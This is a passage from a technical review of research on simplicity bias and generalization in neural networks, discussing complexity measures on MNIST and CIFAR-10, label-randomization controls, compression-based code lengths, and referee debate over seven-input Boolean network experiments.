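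Parity is a more serious exception. It needs 64 DNF terms, the most of any seven-input function, but ordinary networks learned it from 100 examples. The proof about discrete networks therefore does not show that DNF length determines what ordinary networks can learn.

### Images and the critical sample ratio

Mingard and colleagues trained networks with 200-neuron hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. On both datasets, networks with larger weight scales or more layers generalized less well. This resembles the results for simple Boolean targets, but the experiments did not measure the complexity of what the networks learned.

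Mingard and colleagues measured complexity only for the MNIST networks, using the critical sample ratio. They counted two images as nearby if one lay within a small box around the other in the space of possible images.

They trained 1,000 networks on the original labels and repeated the experiment after randomizing 25 or 50 per cent of the labels. With the original labels, the networks with a stronger simplicity bias had clearly lower errors. Their advantage shrank as the labels became more random, just as it had with more complex Boolean targets.

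Randomizing the labels is a useful control because it raises the target's complexity by a known amount. With ten classes and 1,000 images, randomizing a quarter of the labels typically adds about 1,480 bits, even when the original labels are known, and randomizing half adds about 2,420. These figures come from counting the possible changes, so they don't depend on an estimator.

The critical sample ratio is less informative. It measures output changes close to the sampled images, so a short program gets a high score if its output changes often. The measured ratio may also be too low, because no search can check every point in the box around an image. Mingard and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had compared complexity measures on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The success of K_LZ on truth tables therefore does not validate the ratio on images.

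Valle Pérez and colleagues provide another way to estimate the complexity of image labels. They divided the ten classes of each data set into two groups and used a Gaussian process to estimate P(S), the probability that a network with random weights gives the correct labels for all 10,000 training images. Someone who has the images and the architecture can encode the labels in about −log2 P(S) bits. Adding the length of the decoder gives an approximate upper bound on K(labels | images).

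They use P(S) to calculate an upper limit on the generalization error, and one can work backwards from that limit to the code length. For their convolutional network, the results are:

| Data set | Error on new images | Upper limit on error | Implied code length for 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | about 2,050 bits |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | about 2,750 bits |
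| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | about 9,550 bits |

The code lengths fall in the same order as the errors. The CIFAR-10 labels barely compress, as expected at this error rate, since even a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 32 per cent of images needs about 0.9 bits per label. When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomized more of the labels, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude and the error rose.

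These code lengths relate complexity to learning on real images without requiring the outputs to be written as a string in an arbitrary order. But they depend on the network's own inductive bias, so they are not independent evidence that this bias favours short programs. Marty and colleagues' measurements of how easily networks learn a feature have the same limitation. The code lengths may also be too short, because the approximation seems to overestimate probabilities.

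### The dispute over seven-input networks

The referees for the 2025 paper disagreed about whether seven-input networks could support general conclusions. Their reports and the replies appear in *Peer Review File*. One referee wrote that the setup was "extremely unrealistic, and nobody uses such structure empirically", and argued that the title should mention only ten-layer networks with seven Boolean inputs. This referee also rejected Boolean functions as a model of what networks learn.

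Mingard and colleagues replied that they had chosen a small system because it can be analysed in detail and still contains the problem they want to explain, since most of the functions that fit the training data generalize badly. They compared it to the simplified models of magnets that physicists study. They added that infinitely wide networks gave similar results.

Another experiment used 128 Boolean inputs. Networks with the usual weight scale generalized on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with slightly larger weights did not generalize at all. This makes it less likely that the main pattern occurs only with seven inputs.

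However, the larger experiment cannot extend the evidence for K_LZ. A truth table for 128 inputs has about 3 × 10^38 entries, so nobody can write it out and parse it. Tests with 12 to 16 inputs would be more useful for this purpose, because their truth tables have about 4,000 to 65,000 bits. At those lengths K_LZ is more reliable, and the strings are still quick to parse.

None of the three referees in the file asked how accurate K_LZ is for 128-bit strings. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, but one referee described the task as NP-hard, a term for difficult problems that may still be solvable.

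A second referee supported the use of a simple system but asked for more emphasis on the larger experiments and a statistical comparison of the predicted and measured distributions. Mingard and colleagues added both. A third referee thought the theory of infinitely wide networks might already explain why large networks generalize. In that theory, a network generalizes well if a few of the patterns it is biased toward are enough to describe the target. Mingard and colleagues replied that the theory can be used to calculate the error but does not explain why the network is biased toward patterns that suit the target. The third referee then recommended publication.

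The replies also contain a result that complicates the main experiment. The simplicity bias of untrained ReLU networks hardly depends on the weight scale, but when Mingard and colleagues trained such networks to minimize squared error, larger initial weights made them generalize worse. The ReLU networks still performed well when trained with cross-entropy, the loss function in the main experiment.

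They attribute the difference to the last layer, whose scale matters more when the network has to match particular numbers. Initial weights can therefore affect generalization without changing which functions random networks produce. This means that varying the weight scale does not always isolate the effect of simplicity bias, although the result does not show that the same problem affected the tanh networks.

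### From random transformers to trained accuracy

Wadhwa and colleagues used the K_LZ scores of random transformers to predict how accurately the trained versions would classify images, with moderate success, as described earlier.

Their summary score is the area under the cumulative distribution of K_LZ. It equals the top of the complexity range minus the average K_LZ, so a higher score means simpler strings. The ten highest scores were all close to 40.2, and nine of the ten lowest were between about 37.7 and 37.8. The average K_LZ of the two groups therefore differs by about 2.5, the smallest possible step for a 32-bit string, which corresponds to only one extra phrase in one reading direction. A difference this small can still be reliable with 100,000 samples per variant.

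The training results also do not match the usual explanation of why simplicity helps, which concerns the choice among functions that fit the training data perfectly. None of these models came close to a perfect fit. Accuracy on the training images was almost the same as on the test images, at about 47.5 per cent for the most strongly biased variants and 45 per cent for the least biased. The more biased variants learned slightly more from the training images, and this accounts for their higher test accuracy.
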